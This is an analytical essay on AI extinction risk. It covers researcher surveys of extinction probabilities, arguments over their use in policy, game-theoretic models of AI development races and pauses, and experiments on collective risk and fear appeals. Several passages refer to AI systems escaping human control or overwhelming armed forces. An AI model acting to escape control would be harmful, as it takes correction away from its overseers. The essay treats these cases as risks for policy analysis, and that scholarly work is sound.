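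Whether a developer can meet both limits depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it is less than 57% as productive as the example implies, no schedule meets both. Somewhat above that level, the developer can devote everything to safety first and then repeat its original development plan with the larger stock of computers it has by then. This reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. If safety research is as productive as the example implies, customers can lose as little as about 4% under a plan of this kind. Slowing down without doing safety research can raise the risk, because each dangerous model stays in use for longer.

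The same sacrifice also achieves more when the danger is greater. In Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and the developer uses the freed computing power for safety. The chance of catastrophe then falls by 24 percentage points if it started at 75%, and by 11 points if it started at 25%. These figures illustrate the trade-off and are not forecasts, since the risks come from one group's judgment.

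### What researchers say about the probability

All of these calculations need a probability of extinction. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, put it above 10% within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

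*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Respondents guessed the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question had three versions, which asked about future advances in AI, people's inability to control AI, and the next 100 years. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a chance above 10%, and the median answer was 5% or 10%.

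*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study of 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024, reported that only 3% of researchers put existential risk first. The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", so this figure doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 10% chance, and that a flood of false news is almost certain, could reasonably name the false news. Even the most common answer, malicious use, came from only 10.6% of respondents. The study also counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4.0%, as the full list in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* shows.

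The two results are therefore compatible. Grace's team measured how likely researchers think a disaster is, and the UCL team measured what comes to mind first. The UCL result is useful for judging which problems researchers want governments to work on, but it can't be used as a probability in Jones's formula. The answers to another UCL question are better evidence of optimism, since 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. But people can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think it carries a serious risk of extinction.

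The samples differ too. Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, offered payment, and got answers from 15%. The UCL team wrote to nearly 100,000 researchers who had published in AI and related fields, including social scientists, and paid nothing. Its stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses it analysed amount to about 4% of the invitations. AI Impacts uses the 4% figure in its *FAQ*. It ran the Grace survey and so has an interest in the comparison, but its arithmetic is right.

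Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an audience's answers at Harvard to a question adapted from Grace's. Before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. People who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are not typical, and the same could be true of people who choose to fill in a survey about it.

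Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in Grace's survey because he thought many of its questions were written from the viewpoint of people who expect disaster, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the survey's risk estimates would be too high. AI Impacts replies that its invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%. This is good evidence that people strongly worried about AI didn't produce the result, but it also means many respondents were guessing about something they had hardly considered. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise finds that many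 AI experts have had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety.

Both large surveys are also old by the standards of the field. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer one, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A person could favour that policy without expecting extinction.

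### Whether policy should use these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of human extinction caused by AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They consider three ways to estimate a probability. Insurers count past accidents, but AI extinction has no past cases or close analogues. Astronomers use a tested theory to calculate an asteroid's path, but no such theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgment, which they regard as a feeling expressed as a number. A good record on ordinary forecasts doesn't help much, because it reveals little about a forecaster's skill with rare or unprecedented events. They add that a government should justify restrictions on people's freedom with reasons those people can examine, and that an expert's hunch doesn't meet this standard.

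Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be one that evidence could disprove. The UCL team also objects to questions that ask for a single percentage, because the figure hides how uncertain researchers are and how much they disagree.

AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are rough but argues that governments have to guess anyway. A government that lets developers proceed is also guessing how large the harms and benefits will be. Suppose a measure would cost $1,000 per person and halve the risk of extinction. At $10 million per life, the measure is worth the money if the risk is above 0.02%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is implicitly assuming that the risk is lower than that.

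This reply shows that declining to give a number isn't neutral, but it doesn't make the survey numbers any more reliable. Governments can also reject a measure because they doubt it would work or fear its side effects. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, such as better defences against attacks that people could carry out without AI. This approach is sensible for inexpensive measures with other benefits, but it gives little guidance on a long pause, which would be a waste if the risk were negligible and might be essential if it were high.

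One way to judge a safety measure is to calculate how high the risk of extinction would have to be to justify the cost. For a measure that would halve the risk, the break-even point is 0.02% if it costs $1,000 a person and 2% if it costs $100,000. The median researcher's estimate of 5% would justify either measure, while a sceptic's estimate of 0.1% would justify only the cheaper one. The two could therefore agree on the cheaper measure without agreeing on the size of the risk, provided they both accepted that the measure would halve it.

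## How a rival changes the choice to slow down

A break-even calculation assumes that the developer who adopts a safety measure gets the reduction in risk. This can fail when there is a rival, because if one developer stops, another may still build the same dangerous system. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange, in which both men wanted to slow down but were still racing.

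Their position need not be hypocritical. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If they consider those two outcomes equally bad, they will build, because building carries the smaller chance of disaster.

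Sears argued that a threat to humanity is a threat to every nation, so a state that cares about its own survival ought to act on it. Katzke and Futerman accept this premise but point out that the state may face a likelier threat from its rival. In their example, the leaders would choose to slow down if an agreement lowered the risk posed by the rival from 20% to less than the 10% posed by AI, even if they were no more afraid of AI than before.

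### Safety as a tax on speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing more safety slows a team down. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

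A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). The authors then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. If each team's capability falls at random between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

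| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and in most settings adding teams does too. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can also increase the danger. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team knows how close the second one is and can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting safety a little would change the result, so it has less reason to cut.

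In this model, enmity also indirectly measures how much a team fears AI. Only the relative sizes of the losses matter, so making disaster seem much worse has the same effect as making a rival's victory seem less bad. A warning about AI therefore makes the teams more careful only if it raises their fear of disaster more than their fear of losing.

### A worked example

A smaller example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Two rivals each choose to race or to pause, which means developing slowly enough to be safe. Each side values its own safe win at 1, a safe win by its rival at −L, and a catastrophe at −C, so L represents fear of the rival and C represents fear of AI. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if at least one side races and zero if both pause. If both pause, they are equally likely to win. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe.

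If both pause, each side can expect:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−L) = 0.5 − 0.5L

If one side breaks the pause, it can expect:

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−C) = 0.85 − 0.15C

Keeping the pause is better when the first amount is larger than the second, which means:

C > (0.35 + 0.5L) / 0.15

| How bad a rival's win is | C must exceed |
|---|---|
| L = 0: no gain and no loss | 2.33 |
| L = 1: as bad as winning is good | 5.67 |
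| L = 3: three times as bad as winning is good | 12.33 |

Each extra unit of fear of the rival (L) raises the fear of AI (C) needed for restraint by 3.33 units. Suppose a government with L = 1 and C = 6 would keep a pause. A speech then persuades it that both AI and a rival's victory are much more dangerous than it had thought, which raises L to 3 and C to 10. The government would now break the pause, even though it fears AI more than before.

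The example so far has assumed that the rival pauses. If the rival races regardless, a side that pauses can expect −0.85L − 0.15C. A side that also races wins half of the safe outcomes and can expect 0.425 − 0.425L − 0.15C. The catastrophe term, 0.15C, is the same either way, so racing is better by 0.425 + 0.425L however large C is. Pausing alone fails in this example because it gives up the chance of winning without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

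*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak result with a different model. In standard investment theory, the more a firm could lose from a mistake, the more it gains by waiting. The fear of coming second reduces that gain, and the players may race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe would be. In this model the catastrophe falls on everyone, which matters to the result. In the earlier model of *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers are slower and pay extra costs, but the risk falls only on the player who takes it, so a reckless developer endangers its own gains and not its rival's.

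The assumption that a second racer adds no danger is too strong. If two racers created a 25% risk and one created a 15% risk, a lone pause would lower the risk by 10 percentage points. With L = 1, that pause would be worthwhile if C exceeded 8.5. A side deciding whether to pause alone therefore needs to know how much its own racing adds to the risk, which is harder to estimate than the total risk.

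### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust problems

The same example produces two different kinds of game, depending on C. With L = 1, each side can expect the following:

| What happens | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 0.40 | −0.65 |
| It pauses and the rival races | −1.30 | −2.35 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.50 |

When C = 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would rather pause together than race together, but each does better by racing, no matter what the other does. A promise to pause is therefore worthless unless there is a penalty for breaking it.

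When C = 10, each side still does best to race if its rival races, but it now does best to pause if its rival pauses. Both may race anyway because each expects the other to. Game theorists call this situation a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

A side doesn't need to be certain that its rival will pause before pausing itself. With L = 1 and C = 6, just past the threshold for preferring a mutual pause, a side should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above 94%. The required chance falls to 57% at C = 10 and 28% at C = 20. Greater fear of AI can therefore help even after both sides prefer a mutual pause, because each can then tolerate more doubt about the other.

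### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely. Their model has two states and four variables:

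- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states and can be greater than the value of winning.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how unsure everyone is about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take. The larger it is, the less a lead counts.

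Each state either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level s of 0.85. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), and q is a state's own chance of losing. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ. The appendix then gives two thresholds.

To keep a mutual pause: C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

To pause while the rival races: C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

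| Setting | Keeps a mutual pause if C is at least | Pauses alone if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Leader by 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | any value | 1.35 |
| Laggard by 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

The thresholds divide the possible situations into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states fear catastrophe too little to pause, so they race. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. For the equal states in the first row, this happens when C is between 1.59 and 8.86. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake it and races. In the last two rows, this happens when C is between 1.35 and 3.56.

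Subversion complicates Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead gives the leader time for safety measures. A lead makes the leader more willing to pause, as he expects, but it also makes the laggard less willing, because the laggard will probably lose if both sides are careful and so has more to gain from racing recklessly.

Roussel's team gets lower thresholds for a mutual pause than the worked example does and, unlike the example, finds that a lone pause can be rational. One reason is that the loser in the team's model never gets less than 0, so no state can fear defeat as worse than winning nothing. Extending the first formula to W = 2, which makes losing worth −1, raises the threshold for equal states from 1.59 to 4.18. Another is that a lone racer isn't certain to win. Between equal states with σ = 0.1, it wins 82% of the time, and the paused state wins the rest.

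The danger also depends only on how careful the winner was. If only one state pauses, the risk of catastrophe therefore falls from 15% to about 12%, because the paused state sometimes wins and is then safe. This reasonably describes slow, careful development, but it doesn't fit a state that has actually stopped, which can't win. The authors acknowledge that the loser might also build its own superintelligence later, which would bring back the danger the winner had avoided.

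They add that a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because concern about AI has risen since 2023. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, which are good evidence of that rise. But their formulas depend on C relative to W, and someone who signs a letter about extinction may also have become more afraid of losing to China. A poll covering both fears would be more useful.

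### How strong is the case for a trust problem?

Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of those who want to race to superintelligence and argue that the race is a trust problem. If superintelligence would be as decisive in war as Aschenbrenner expects, rivals have an incentive to strike first, as he acknowledges. An AI able to defeat the armed forces of great powers would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states that understood these dangers would prefer mutual restraint.

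This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that winning the race is safe, but it doesn't fully establish that the game is a trust problem. The paper shows that racing is dangerous and that both sides would be better off if neither raced, but both are also true in a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust problem, each state must also prefer restraint even when it could race alone and win, which depends on whether its leaders think the dangers outweigh the prize. In the worked example, a C of 3 is a serious danger, but each side would still break the pause.

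*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the probability of doom above which the race becomes a trust problem. In its model, if both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence and each gets 0, while a side that builds alone either wins or destroys everyone. The cutoff is W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1%. One reader objected that winning might be worth far more to a leader personally, since superintelligence could let them live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

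Unlike the threshold in the worked example, this cutoff doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, because the rivals agree to different things. In the post, a pause means that nobody wins. In the example, a pause is a slower race that somebody still wins, so a side that keeps its promise may lose anyway. At a 15% risk, an agreement not to build holds when catastrophe is more than 5.67 times as bad as winning is good, whatever the value of L. The threshold for a slowdown is 2.33 when L = 0 and 12.33 when L = 3. A full stop is therefore easier to sustain than a slowdown for rivals who greatly fear each other (L = 3), but harder for rivals with L = 0.

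Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first to build AGI would bring complete dominance. A small lead may not be enough, since an AI that could overwhelm today's armed forces might not overwhelm a rival whose AI is only slightly worse. Large leads are hard to build because a state that falls behind can steal the leader's model, copy its methods or sabotage its data centres. Very rapid self-improvement by an AI could produce a large lead, but it also makes loss of control more likely, in which case nobody would have the advantage.

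Four payoff tables set out the argument, beginning with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. The risks of a race lower the value of mutual racing to 1. Doubts that winning would bring dominance lower racing alone to 3, the same as mutual restraint, and the benefits of cooperation raise mutual restraint to 5. The result is a trust problem, in which each side does better by holding back only if the other does too. Only the order of the numbers matters, and the authors chose them to express their conclusions, so the tables clarify the argument but add no evidence for it. The doubts about dominance are the most useful part, because they could persuade even a government that isn't worried about losing control of AI.

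Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a state's own racing makes its rival more likely to race. Under a proposal known as mutual assured AI malfunction, states would threaten to disable any project that came close to superintelligence. This would make it less attractive for a state to race alone, but they warn that if sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, states could enforce the threat only with missiles.

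### Testing the premises

Most of these models have two players, usually the United States and China, but the number of players may matter. Armstrong and colleagues find that at full enmity, when nobody knows any team's capability, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 60%. A pause also has to hold for every developer that could win alone, so each new one could break it. Governments aren't single players either. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president who faces an election within four years may value a quick success more than the country does.

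**Shared beliefs.** *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, assumes that both countries see the same benefits and risks. It finds that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though they may still race. Without shared beliefs, the less frightened side decides the outcome. Suppose L = 1 for both sides in the worked example, but C is 10 for one and 3 for the other. The second side will break any pause, and if the first knows this, it will race too, despite its greater fear. A warning that persuades only one country may therefore change nothing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation,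 but only if leaders recognise them.

**Verifiable pauses.** Katzke and Futerman, like Aschenbrenner's critic, think superintelligence projects would be too large to hide. They concede that a ban would be harder to monitor if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Inspections can also reveal military secrets, which is one reason arms control treaties are rare.

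Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study rivals that can respond to each other over time. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the better AI gets ahead of the safety research. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable. At high risk, constant racing is no longer stable. In one of their examples, with intermediate risk, a leader facing a determined racer earns 0.3448 if it races and 0.3396 if it slows down, so it races even though the difference is small.

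Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth by keeping to a safe speed. If a firm can work in secret for some time before it releases a model, pacing becomes harder, because the firm can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. At intermediate risk, pacing may then survive only if that period of secrecy is short. The paper suggests that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten it. It notes that pacing would be easier if the firms, which care only about their own profits, also counted the harm to everyone else.

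This differs from Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous because the two models are about different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn how close their rivals are and choose once, so they can't respond if a rival cuts corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has kept to the safe speed and can speed up if it hasn't. If it can be designed, an inspection regime that confirms compliance while revealing little about capability would avoid most of the conflict between the two findings.

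Even good monitoring can't replace trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Describing a rival as a fanatic who will never slow down could have the same effect as low trust does in this model, even if the description is false.

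The thresholds depend heavily on the probability of catastrophe. With L = 1, C must exceed 5.67 if the risk is 15%, but 19 if it is 5%. Roussel's team bases its 15% on surveys of researchers, but the median answers in the largest of these, by Grace and colleagues, were lower. The thresholds also assume that a mutual pause is perfectly safe. If a pause left a 10% risk, the threshold would rise from 5.67 to 17. Two governments could therefore agree about how terrible a catastrophe would be but disagree about whether to keep a pause, because one of them doubts that it would make AI much safer.

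## What experiments show about fear and willingness to act

The race models assume that people weigh a disaster against the alternatives and act on the result. Researchers have tested this assumption with frightening messages about health, more recently with messages about AI, and with games in which a group loses money unless its members pay to prevent the loss. The participants were mostly students and survey respondents, so the results may not apply to the heads of AI companies and governments.

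### Games with a shared disaster

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) introduced the basic game. Six players each received €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to the others. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing all of it. The risk, which the players knew from the start, was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the last ten.

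A fair share of the target was €20, half of a player's money. The middle columns show what a player could expect to take home:

| Risk of losing everything | If nobody pays | If everybody pays a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

More groups succeeded when the risk was higher, but groups facing a 10% risk had a sensible reason not to contribute enough. Each member would have had to pay €20 of their €40 to avoid an expected loss of €4. Their failure therefore doesn't show that people would ignore a 10% chance of extinction, since extinction is far worse than losing €40 and a six-week delay costs a developer far less than half of what it owns.

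The result at 90% risk is more worrying. Paying was worth five times as much as doing nothing, and everyone knew the odds, yet half the groups still failed, most of them narrowly. Each player could save money by paying a little less and hoping the others would make up the difference, and a stronger warning wouldn't have removed that incentive.

Communication seems to help. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a similar game in Australia. Groups that missed the target were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money, so the expected loss was the same as in Milinski's riskiest version. But these players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, without being bound by either, and nine of ten groups succeeded. According to *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against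 collective risks*, a study of a similar game, communication helps cooperative players keep contributing when their group falls behind but has no effect on genuine free riders.

### Knowing where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) asked which kind of uncertainty makes groups fail to prevent a shared loss. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. In other versions, the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200, or both were random. Students proposed a group target and made individual pledges before they bought anything.

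| What the students knew | Average proposed target (chips) | Average number bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss and the threshold | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Only the threshold | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the loss | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold caused it to collapse. When the threshold is known, a single chip can decide whether the group avoids the loss. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine students have bought 135. The tenth must buy the last 15, which costs €6. Stopping one chip short would save €1 but lose €15, so the student has a clear incentive to buy them all. The incentive is the same when the loss is uncertain but averages €15.

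If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the student who buys the chip, and the chip also pays that student €0.05. An expensive chip costs €1, so the student loses money by buying it even though it is worth €2 to the group, and the uncertainty therefore turns a trust problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

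By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth buying at these prices only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested several ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. According to the summary by Hurlstone and colleagues, four of ten groups avoided disaster when the range was 10 chips wide, and none did when it was 20 or wider.

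Hurlstone's team also tested the effect of giving groups better information halfway through. Groups began with a threshold somewhere between $0 and $240, and some later received a warning that narrowed the range. The average chance of avoiding disaster was 42% without a warning, 38% after a vague warning ($84 to $156) and 61% after a precise one ($108 to $132). The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half, but with only ten groups in each version, the improvement from 42% to 61% could be due to chance. Most groups that received the precise warning still aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, and only two of the ten contributed the extra $2 per player that would have made them completely safe.

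AI looks much more like the games with an unknown threshold. Nobody knows how capable a model has to be before its developer loses control of it, or whether one more month of delay would make the difference. If the results carry over, evidence of where the threshold lies would increase cooperation more than evidence that makes the danger sound worse, but it would have to be far more precise than anything researchers can offer today. However, Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment in which groups cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when the harm grew gradually with no threshold.

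Students who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than the other groups, then bought about half as many chips. When they knew the loss but not the threshold, 82% bought fewer chips than they had pledged, whereas 98% of those who knew the threshold kept or exceeded their pledges. Ambitious declarations about AI safety are therefore weak evidence of what the signatories will do when their own sacrifice might make no difference.

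These games are easier than an AI race in some respects. A generous player can make up for a selfish one, but if one developer builds an uncontrollable system, the others' caution may not help. Players also win no prize for overtaking the rest, so fear of a rival doesn't affect their choices. But governments can punish those who don't contribute, which the students couldn't do. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest trade restrictions against countries that stay outside a treaty, so that the penalty no longer depends on where the natural threshold lies.

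Governments also act on behalf of other people. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which groups elected representatives to play a collective-risk game for them and could vote them out afterwards. Voters tended to elect selfish players, who contributed little and left fairer players to cover most of the shortfall. The groups gained overall, but the selfish representatives and their voters gained most. A similar arrangement could work for AI if fairer countries can make up for what selfish ones fail to contribute, but it would fail if safety requires every leading country to slow down.

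### Fear and a way out

In the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992, frightened people act against a threat if they believe that the recommended action works and that they can carry it out. Otherwise, they tend to manage their fear rather than the danger, for example by denying the threat or avoiding the subject.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined data from 248 samples, totalling 27,372 participants. Frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the typical person who received one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message also assured people that they could do something effective, and 0.21 when it didn't. The researchers found no conditions under which fear backfired.

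*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), an earlier and much smaller analysis, is less encouraging. It included only six experiments, all of which varied both the threat and the effectiveness of the response, and measured what people did. In those, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people had an effective response. Six experiments are not many, but behaviour is a stricter test than attitudes or intentions, which Tannenbaum's team included in its average. It is fairly safe to say that fear is more useful when a remedy is available, but researchers still dispute whether it achieves anything without one.

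An AI developer can slow down but may doubt that doing so would help. A chief executive who expects every competitor to carry on is like a smoker who has heard that quitting won't reduce the risk of cancer. A more alarming forecast would probably do little to persuade that executive to slow down, but good evidence that competitors will slow down too could help a lot. The race models support the same conclusion for a different reason.

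Tannenbaum's team also found that fear works better for one-off actions than for repeated ones, so it may be better at motivating a single delay than an open-ended policy of restraint. Most research on fear appeals concerns personal health, though, and people who stop smoking don't lose ground to a rival who continues. The effect sizes therefore can't be applied to AI companies, even if the reasoning about remedies can.

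### Messages about AI

Critics often complain that existential-threat framing draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

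The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These changes are modest, roughly as expected from five headlines. Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. In every group in that experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

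This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have room for only one worry about AI, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true of institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that funding, expertise and regulators' attention could still shift even if individuals' concerns don't. In *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue more broadly that people have a finite pool of worry, and that vivid stories such as the *Terminator* films could leave too little of it for climate change. Their argument is philosophical, and Hoes and Gilardi's main results neither confirm nor refute it, because those results concern AI's own harms.

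A longer message can have a larger effect, at least on a willing audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a discussion at a Harvard event. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates least. These answers, given just after a persuasive talk, don't show that respondents would accept a cost to reduce the risk.

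*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Respondents saw four messages at a time and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

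Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and all four argue for mobilising the public through everyday concerns, so the result suits their strategy. However, they accept that AI could cause human extinction and have no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail. The larger problem is that the test ranks messages against each other, and a message can come last and still persuade people. Without a group that saw no message, the test can't show whether existential warnings increase action, reduce it or have no effect.

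Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and a single odd message, about AI as a therapist, pulled down the average for mental health. The winning theme may be less useful than its rank suggests, because participants in the team's focus groups often saw the threat to their jobs as something to solve by retraining and didn't connect it to politics.

Trippenbach and colleagues think existential warnings fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate an AI takeover to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. The first explanation also fits poorly with Tannenbaum's finding that frightening messages generally work. A simpler possible explanation is that ordinary people can do very little about extinction, while a parent can at least keep a child away from a chatbot.

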